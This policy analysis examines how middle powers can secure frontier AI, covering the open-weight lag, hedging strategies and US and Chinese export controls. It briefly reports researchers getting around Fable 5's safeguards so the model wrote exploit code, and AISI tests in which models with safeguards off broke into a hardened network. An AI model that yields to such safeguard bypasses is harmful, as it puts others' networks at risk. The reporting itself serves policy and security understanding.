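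The benefits of WAICO membership are modest so far. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) lists China's offers to developing countries in general, which a country need not join WAICO to receive. They include 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres run with regional bodies such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Even if only WAICO's other 37 members used the training places, each would get about 27 a year. The functions that Magliveras describes do not entitle members to chips or models, and in that respect WAICO is much like Pax Silica.

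Schaefer sees WAICO as a way to move the Global South onto Chinese AI. She thinks China's earlier technology bodies achieved little, but that WAICO is more attractive because American frontier models are too expensive for many of these countries and they are tired of following others' rules. She will not be convinced until a wider range of countries signs up. SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, leaves open whether members will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese standards.

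### Is European technological sovereignty an illusion?

In June 2026 the EU published a package of measures on technological sovereignty, which it defined as the ability to develop, control and scale critical technologies. A Chinese academic, apparently Huang Ping, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, replied that this may prove an "illusion" (Wang, 2026, *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI*). The academic argues that the United States and China dominate AI, so middle powers will have to rely on one or the other and will therefore be the "core markets" over which the two compete. Beijing should, in the academic's view, use the opening that Donald Trump has given it to make its products "indispensable" to middle powers.

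Yao and Huang make a friendlier version of this argument to Europeans. They point out that European companies' share of Europe's cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. They argue that Europe cannot fully escape American technology soon, so it should aim to be able to switch suppliers, which means keeping Chinese suppliers as an option. They accept strict European rules on security and data, but object to the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act because, for the most sensitive uses, it would also consider who owns a supplier and the nationality of its staff.

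The "illusion" argument is right about complete self-sufficiency, which almost nobody proposes, but it does not count against a fallback for emergencies. The two arguments are also hard to reconcile, because if Beijing made its products indispensable, Europeans would lose the ability to change suppliers that Yao and Huang promise them.

Europe would also have little to bargain with if China later changed its terms. China still needs European chipmaking equipment, but Europe needs Chinese rare earths more urgently. "We don't have an equivalent choke point," Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations said in Euronews' *Europe depends on China. Here's where China still depends on Europe* (2026). Yao and Huang make a good case for keeping Chinese models as one option among several, but not for depending on them.

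### Technological swing states

Hedging is already common in Southeast Asia. Lee, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says governments there broadly agree that the US–China rivalry will dominate their future and that no other middle power can do much to change that. Washington would prefer that they choose a side, and Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (May 2025) described American policy as an attempt to force countries to choose between American and Chinese AI.

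*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) gives the most developed account of how a country can avoid choosing a side. Tran uses "swing state", a term from American elections, for countries that have technical ability and room to manoeuvre but cannot impose rules on others. These countries have influence partly because AI is hard to understand. Neither great power can fully check what the other's systems do, so both have to rely on audits, certificates and other procedures, which a country they both trust can help to design and run. Tran finds three strategies and illustrates each with one country.

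**Delay and hedging.** South Korea makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips. It is an American ally, but in 2024 it sent more than half of its chip exports to China. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Samsung and SK Hynix risked being unable to maintain their Chinese factories. The South Korean government did not break with either side and obtained American waivers that let the factories keep receiving equipment. Tran compares the waivers to financial options because they gave the companies time before they had to commit billions. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was threatening to withdraw the waivers.

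**Selective alignment.** Singapore works with each power on particular subjects, such as cybersecurity or digital trade, without joining either side overall. Low (2025) notes in *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly* that Google and Meta have research centres there, and so do Alibaba and Huawei. Tran thinks Singapore can align selectively more easily than South Korea because Singapore's strengths are in data, standards and software, which are easier to redirect than a chip factory. Low warns that few countries could copy a city-state with Singapore's wealth, efficiency and location.

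India tries to mediate between different AI rules and influence their purpose. It belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, but also speaks for developing countries. As G20 chair in 2023, India shifted attention from security towards development and inclusion, and Tran reports that similar language appeared in later negotiations.

### How strong is the evidence for hedging?

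Tran reconstructs events from policy documents, news reports and earlier research, and uses network theory to describe each country's position. Tran calls the study an initial exploration, does not claim that the three governments consciously followed these strategies, and does not offer a full causal theory. The case studies show that such manoeuvres are possible, but not how often they succeed, because Tran did not compare these countries with similar ones that tried and failed, or that chose a side early and did better.

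Some of the successes were also fragile. Tran says top-tier status under the AI Diffusion Framework, an American plan for rationing chip exports, gave South Korea some protection. But the Trump administration scrapped the plan in May 2025, before its main rules took effect.

The three countries have since moved towards Washington by joining Pax Silica and signing the San Francisco Declaration. None of them is on SESEC's August list of WAICO members, although a country can join both WAICO and Pax Silica, as Kazakhstan has. All three can still trade with China and use its open-weight models, so these moves do not mean that hedging has failed. But they have found it easier to keep Chinese customers and software than to stay out of American-led groups.

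The strategies also secure different things. South Korea gained time for its factories, Singapore attracted investment from both sides, and India won influence over the wording of international agreements. None of these guarantees a supply of frontier AI. A country that wanted that guarantee would also need a practical measure, such as keeping a tested Chinese model on its own chips alongside its American subscriptions.

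### Turning to China as leverage

Davidson's plan for bargaining with Washington, published by Forethought, depends on a more confrontational use of China. It is meant for democracies that matter to the AI supply chain, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and EU countries. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. If these countries would keep helping the United States against China even after Washington refused them frontier AI, Washington could refuse without losing anything.
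2. They therefore need a plan B, and China is the only other source of frontier AI.
3. If American officials believe that these countries would turn to China, they have a reason to keep supplying them.

Ultimately, this means threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. Davidson admits the idea is far outside accepted opinion, but thinks this could change as governments recognize how AI affects their security.

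The argument is incomplete, because a threat works only if carrying it out would be better than backing down. Suppose Chinese AI is worth €70 billion a year to a country that has lost American access. Turning to China makes sense only if American retaliation and weaker military protection would cost the country less than €70 billion a year. If they would cost more, American officials can work that out and ignore the threat. The country could also get much of the €70 billion by downloading Chinese open-weight models, which gives it less reason to redirect chips, the step that would hurt Washington most.

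The countries that could withhold the most important AI hardware from the United States also tend to need its protection. Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, and China claims Taiwan as its territory. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces in a region where China is the strongest military power. The Netherlands, home to the chipmaking machine company ASML, depends on NATO. Brazil and Indonesia could turn to China more easily, but they do not make the chips or machines that the United States needs. Davidson's best reply is that if the United States withheld decisive military technology from its allies, it would already be a poor protector. American officials might also worry a great deal about even a small chance of losing Taiwan's chips to China.

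China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have about 720 million people, compared with China's 1.4 billion. If China split its compute evenly across all these people, its own compute per person would fall by about a third. But Beijing would presumably serve its own companies and army first. The chips in Davidson's threat would ease this shortage, but not at once. Taiwanese factories could start making Huawei's designs fairly soon, while new Chinese factories built around Dutch machines would take years.

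**American retaliation.** Washington could stop exports of Nvidia chips or deny South Korean companies the permission they need to equip their factories in China. It could also pressure American cloud companies, which Yao and Huang note include the five largest in the EU. According to Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), the Trump administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese models altogether. Even a ban limited to the United States would be a problem for a German company that sold Americans software built on Kimi K3.

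Davidson's reasoning also applies to China. A country that had broken with the United States would have no other great power to turn to if China then raised its prices or withheld its best models. Threatening to switch to China therefore gives a country more bargaining power than actually switching.

A government could make a smaller, more credible threat by running a Chinese open-weight model in part of its civil service, keeping its applications portable, and telling American companies that it will move more work to the Chinese model if their terms get worse. It would not have to sell chips to China or leave an alliance. If it did move the work, American companies would lose revenue, but the United States would keep its lead over China, so this threat is more likely to win lower prices than guaranteed access to the newest models.

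## How much a country loses by using AI that trails the best

A country that runs Chinese open-weight models on its own chips, or pools money for a modest model, is using AI some months behind the best. If that lag does little harm, the country has no reason to join a $500 billion frontier project or to give up much for American access, but if it does a lot, these cheaper options won't be enough. The harm depends on whether the country is using AI to defend computer networks, run its economy or build the next generation of AI.

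### How large the lag is

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day of the period, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date.

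"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these samples. If the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, can carry out cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on short tasks. On long simulated attacks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives comparable figures for particular skills, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) does so using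 a different general index.

| Ability | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard | Epoch AI |
| General (different index) | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
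| Cyberattack | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Cyberattack | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cyberattack | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures show no clear trend. The general lag grew slightly, AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk, and Epoch AI's later cyber figure is at the top of AISI's range. The same figures also apply to China because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 also outscored Alibaba's flagship Qwen 3.6 Max.

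The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that American labs do not always release their best models. A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in capability. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on yaroslavvb's index, the same as an American model that was 3.4 months old, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

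The best models have also been improving faster since Epoch AI made its general estimate. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 159 on Epoch AI's index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The best score had previously risen by about 14 points a year. Chinese models have improved too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests in July, though Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, published those results.

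A government with few chips faces a longer delay than any in the table. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

### Attackers with the newest models

AISI's latest test gives the strongest evidence that a lag of a few months can matter. AISI and the American security company SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

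Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary users should not get the same results. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limits of the test. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. An alert security team might well have noticed something in 15 hours.

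These conditions do not explain why one model always succeeded and another always failed, since AISI ran both on the same network. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with GPT-5.6 Sol in between, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). The two models were therefore at most a little over four months apart. At a lag of six to seven months, the best open-weight model available in early September would have matched the frontier of February or March, before GPT-5.6 Sol was released.

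Other tests show a smaller jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the security company's "hard" challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any in the most difficult category. The older model was still capable, and Zero Energy may have been only slightly too hard for it.

### What this means for defenders

AISI tested only attack, but the result should still worry defenders with older models. If the owner of a network like Zero Energy had used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for weaknesses, the model would have found no way in. The owner might then have decided the network was safe, a few months before a newer model could break into it every time.

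Early access also gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses using the best closed models, before anyone can download a model of similar ability and remove its safeguards. A country that relies on open-weight models gets no head start, because its defenders and attackers receive each new model on the same day. Britain got a head start without building a frontier model when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release.

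Most attacks do not need the newest AI, however. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, often cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access. None of the attacks exploited new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). A hospital that installs updates promptly and controls who can log in would be safe from many of these attacks, whichever model it uses.

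Countries without frontier AI also benefit when software makers use it to fix flaws, because the fixes reach everyone who installs the update. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's head as saying that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. But Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, so slow updating has become more dangerous.

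A better model helps little if an organisation cannot act on what the model finds. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that an NCSC official argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Older models can still be useful in an emergency. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

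A country using older models can therefore probably cope with ordinary criminals, but would be at a serious disadvantage against a hostile state with frontier AI. It could reduce this danger by getting the newest models for its security agencies and the operators of its most important networks, which is a much smaller request than access for the whole economy. But the cyber capabilities it would need are also the ones the US government is most nervous about sharing. Leicht told Reed that American officials had kept Anthropic's Fable off the open market because its cyber abilities frightened them.

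### Whether small leads compound

Leicht expects AI to make economic competition so close that slightly weaker models could put whole national industries at a disadvantage. His example is high-frequency trading, in which firms spend enormous sums to be microseconds faster than their rivals. He told Reed that a country with better AI could also patent its discoveries before anyone else made them. Patents are perhaps the best reason to think a short lead could have lasting effects, because they usually last 20 years. If two countries' AI systems found the same battery material three months apart, the first country could keep the second from using it until the 2040s.

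He also argues that companies and campaigners with better AI than the government's could swamp officials with regulatory filings and legal challenges. This seems less worrying, since a six-month-old model should be able to read and sort most of them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. If they are right, a hospital that needs three years to reorganise its appointments around AI will lose little by using a model that is four months behind.

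Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) concludes that countries such as Britain and Canada should concentrate on using AI widely. It argues that models close to the best are good enough for most work in manufacturing, health care and shipping, but not for some military uses.

American figures support the case for slow change. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December 2026, although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI at work daily in the third quarter. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. These businesses can buy the best models in the world, so something other than access is holding most of them back.

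Wider use could more than make up for a worse model. Suppose the best model saves its daily users 5% of their working time, and 16% of a country's employees use it daily. That country saves 0.8% of its total working time. If a second country's older model saves daily users only 4%, but 32% of employees there use it daily, the second country saves about 1.3%.

This argument assumes that people will keep using AI as a tool inside existing organisations. A company run mostly by AI agents could switch to a better model in an afternoon, and the change would soon affect its rivals. Leicht worries about such companies and wants governments to make it easier for workers to move into tasks that AI does badly. Like Kapoor and colleagues, he wants organisations to change faster.

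For now, a lag of four to seven months probably does little harm to most of the economy. Finance, software and drug discovery are the most likely exceptions, because firms in those fields can act quickly on a better answer or patent it.

### Who captures the gains

History suggests that countries can benefit from a technology without having invented it. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

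Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how technologies spread over two centuries in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They found that new technologies had begun reaching poor countries with less of a lag behind rich ones, but that the gap in how intensively the two groups used them had grown. Together, these changes account for about 80% of the divergence in incomes since 1820.

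AI could turn out differently if it replaces workers on a large scale. Suppose a German insurer replaces €10 million of salaries with €2 million of American AI services. Germany loses the income tax on those salaries, and the tax on the insurer's extra profit of up to €8 million may not make up for it. Leicht points out in *The Awareness Gap* that the United States can tax the AI developer more easily than other countries can. Leicht fears that a country that adopts too little AI to benefit from it could still lose jobs to foreign competitors that use it, and then be unable to pay for supporting its unemployed.

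Germany would have this tax problem whether the insurer used this month's American model or last year's. The problem is therefore a reason to own shares in AI companies or to keep their prices low through competition, including from Chinese open-weight models.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead is most likely to compound in AI research, because AI systems help build their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often AI agents could finish, without help, the research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

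To get a rough upper limit on the effect, suppose a lab's work consisted entirely of such tasks and the agents did their share instantly. In March, people would still have had to do 77% of the work, so the lab could have worked at most 1.3 times as fast as without AI. In October, they would have had to do 54%, raising the maximum to 1.85 times. A competitor still using agents as good as those of March would work at about 70% of OpenAI's speed and need a year to do what OpenAI did in eight and a half months.

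The real difference is surely smaller, because staff chose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results, and many experiments can't finish faster than the chips can run them. The agents were also much better at some jobs than others, succeeding in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

A follower could buy agents from an American lab, as Leicht's moonshot would. But the lab can use its newest agents internally before it sells them, and it can charge what it likes. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A follower whose 1,000 researchers each used that much would pay $600 million a year, much of it to its competitors.

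All of this could harm a country that does not build models, but only indirectly, by lengthening the lag in everything else. If the leading labs' agents keep improving at this rate, a country that plans for open-weight models to be six months behind could find them a year or two behind.

### Why followers need a visible frontier

So far, coming close to a leading model months later has taken much less compute than building the leading model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the training compute that OpenAI used. It labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and neither figure appears to include compute used in failed experiments.

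Followers save money partly because the leader has already found out what works. Once OpenAI showed that models improve when they reason at length before answering, other developers knew the idea was worth using their chips on. They can also test a released model to see where their own falls short, hire people who worked on it, and train on its answers. If American labs stopped releasing their best models and used them only internally, followers would lose most of this help. The measured lag might even shrink, because Epoch AI and AISI can compare only the models they can test.

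In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error, but the weaker model learns only about the kinds of question the developer asked.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July 2026, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people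 familiar with Chinese AI development called it one factor among several.

This dispute matters to middle powers even if they never distil a model. If the American official is right, labs that learned to block distillation would slow the progress of the Chinese models that many countries see as their fallback. A European follower would suffer too. Leicht describes the business of companies such as Mistral and Cohere as a mixture of real innovation, quick copying and "shameless distillation".

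He also doubts that followers can cover their costs for long. If following always costs a tenth as much as leading, and the cost of leading rises from $10 billion to $100 billion, the cost of following rises from $1 billion to $10 billion. The follower's revenue may not rise to match, because customers who will pay a high price usually want the best model. With free Chinese models competing for the remaining customers, a middle-power follower is hard to justify except as insurance.

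### What would settle the question

Most of the evidence so far compares models with each other, but governments need to know how using the weaker one affects people. AISI could test this for security by repeating the Zero Energy test with defenders. A frontier model would attack the network while the defenders used either the same model or one six months older. If the attacks succeeded about equally often in both cases, a six-month lag would matter little for defence.

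To estimate the economic loss, a large company could give the newest model to a randomly chosen half of its offices and a six-month-old model to the other half. It would update both on the same schedule to keep the gap constant, and compare output and profit after a year or two. Several companies in different industries would have to do this, because a law firm's results would be little help in predicting a chemicals company's.

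In AI research, the best sign would be the lag itself, measured on private tests that developers cannot prepare for. If the lag grew during 2027, as American labs handed more of their research to agents, that would support Leicht's view that leads compound. It would also help to compare Chinese models from before and after American labs made distillation much harder. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, governments could rely on open-weight models with much more confidence.

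## How reliable access from a great power has proved

A country that cannot accept a lag of several months has to use the newest American models, and it can do so only while the US government and the developers allow it. Since January 2025, the US government has several times restricted, or planned to restrict, foreign access to AI chips or models. China proposed its own controls in October 2026.

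| Start | Subject | Instrument | Who lost what | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI chips | Published US regulation | Most countries would have faced import limits | Withdrawn in May 2025, before the limits applied |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 chip | Private US notice to Nvidia | Chinese buyers lost a chip designed for them | About three months |
| December 2025 | UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal | Suspended talks | Britain lost a promise of closer cooperation | Stalled since |
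| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own decision | Everyone outside a chosen group went without | Two months, until a safer version went on sale |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unpublished US export order | Every user lost both models | 19 days for Fable 5; less for some American users of Mythos 5, but longer for foreign ones |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 | US request to OpenAI | Everyone except approved customers had to wait | OpenAI expected a few weeks |
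| October 2026 | Chinese AI technology | Draft Chinese regulation | Foreigners might find it harder to run new Chinese models on their own servers | Comments closed on 15 November |

### Restrictions on chips in 2025

The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Framework a week before leaving office. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could keep buying American AI chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Most other countries could each import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, although companies that Washington approved could buy more. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, were in this middle group. Each one's limit was half the number of chips the EU then planned to put in a single gigafactory.

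The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No country lost any chips because of the limits. But Poland was placed in the middle group and then released from it through no action of its own, and anyone planning a data centre there had to deal with two opposite American policies within four months.

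Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, a US rival rather than an ally, to comply with earlier export rules. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 there, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. The case shows foreign buyers that a product that complies with export rules may later be restricted, and that a restriction justified by national security may still be negotiable.

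### Britain's stalled deal and the first Mythos model

Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, in September 2025. That December, the Financial Times reported that the United States had suspended work on it. American officials were unhappy with Britain's position in trade talks, where disputes included its digital services tax and food standards.

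Britain lost no chips or models, and the investments American companies had announced alongside the deal were separate commitments. Still, Washington had made cooperation on AI depend on a dispute about something else. A country can face this kind of pressure however much it reduces the security risk of its data centres.

In April 2026 the restriction came from a company, Anthropic, which shared its Mythos model with only a limited group. It thought the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that selling it widely would be dangerous. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by June through Project Glasswing. The five it names (Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft) are all American, though Anthropic has also mentioned international partners.

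Britain has the clearest record of early access among allied governments, because its AISI tested Mythos Preview that April. Most other countries had to wait for companies such as Microsoft to fix the flaws the model found. A German electricity company, for example, could not use the model to search its own software for flaws.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that redirect many cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to Glasswing partners for defensive work.

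At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. LBC reported that it also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

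The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tried the same tasks on weaker models, and that all of those tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were sound, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something a Chinese model could already do.

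A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Others suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that this history made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive.

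Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June he withdrew the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stopped harmless coding work more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. Lutnick warned Anthropic in a letter that his department might bring back the licence requirement if the company did not keep its commitments.

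### The legal basis

The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security, its most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but this order applied to all foreigners.

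The order applied to people inside the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national-security reasons.

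When a rule is published in draft, an allied government can read it, send comments and ask for an exemption, as many did with the chip tiers. It can do none of this when a private letter takes effect on a Friday evening. Businesses also have little warning. Greenberg Traurig notes that the interruption could affect any company whose software automatically switches to the newest model, even if nobody there had decided to use Fable 5.

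### What allies lost and how they reacted

Users could still get every other Anthropic model, including Opus 4.8, the company's best before Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also still on sale. A hospital that had been using Opus 4.8 in May would have noticed no change.

Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days before the suspension, so hardly anyone could have reorganized important work around it. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of how a country would cope with losing a model that its ministries had used for two years.

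Mythos 5 is the more worrying case for allies. After Lutnick's letter of 26 June, Anthropic restored it only to American organisations and said it was still working with the government on access for others. On 7 July, still only some "trusted" American organisations had access, according to the Reuters report *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026). The Pax Silica declaration does not define its "trusted partners", and the Commerce Department chose American organisations when it had to select trusted partners in June.

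Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but the order, as Anthropic described it, still covered British citizens like any other foreigners. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote "I have no words" in astonishment that the government would sell advanced chips to China but ban Britain from the best American models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

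Allied governments did not break with Washington over the order. G7 leaders met American AI executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, in Evian five days later. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration before access to the models was restored, and Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. The signatories may have judged the interruption minor, or they may have thought complaining would make things worse, so their signatures are poor evidence that they felt reassured.

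### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary testing framework

OpenAI limited its next model at the government's request, without a formal order. On 26 June it announced that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, with a wider release planned for the following weeks.

Buying from several American companies protects a country against a dispute between Washington and one of them, but not against a government policy that covers them all. After the Anthropic order, foreign customers could still turn to OpenAI for GPT-5.5, but two weeks later the government was holding back OpenAI's newest model as well. This suggests that Washington wanted to do more than punish Anthropic.

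The policy began with an executive order of 2 June 2026, ten days before the suspension. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a framework under which developers could submit powerful models before release. The government would have up to 30 days to examine a model before the developer shared it with trusted partners. General release usually follows that sharing, so customers might wait longer, the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days, Lawfare reported.

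Submitting a model is voluntary, but a developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic may not feel free to refuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November. Foreign governments therefore cannot check whether it treats their companies the same as American ones.

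A 30-day delay would not be a disaster in itself, because open-weight models trail the best American ones by roughly four to seven months. A foreign customer that waited a month would still get the American model three to six months before it could download an equivalent. The delay would matter most in cyber defence, where American companies could spend that month fixing their own networks. Some allies can get access earlier, as Britain did with GPT-6.2 Astra, but most countries have no institute that American developers would ask.

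### Chinese limits, reported and proposed

China began discussing similar limits soon afterwards. Potkin's report of 7 July described a month of meetings between Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The talks covered both open-weight and closed models, as well as models the companies had not yet released. Potkin's sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. Later that month the Financial Times reported officials were also considering controls on training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

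The Chinese officials had much the same worries as the American ones. They feared that Washington might use Mythos to attack Chinese software, and they wanted to keep valuable technology at home. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three levels of control on open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a form, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China or remain unpublished.

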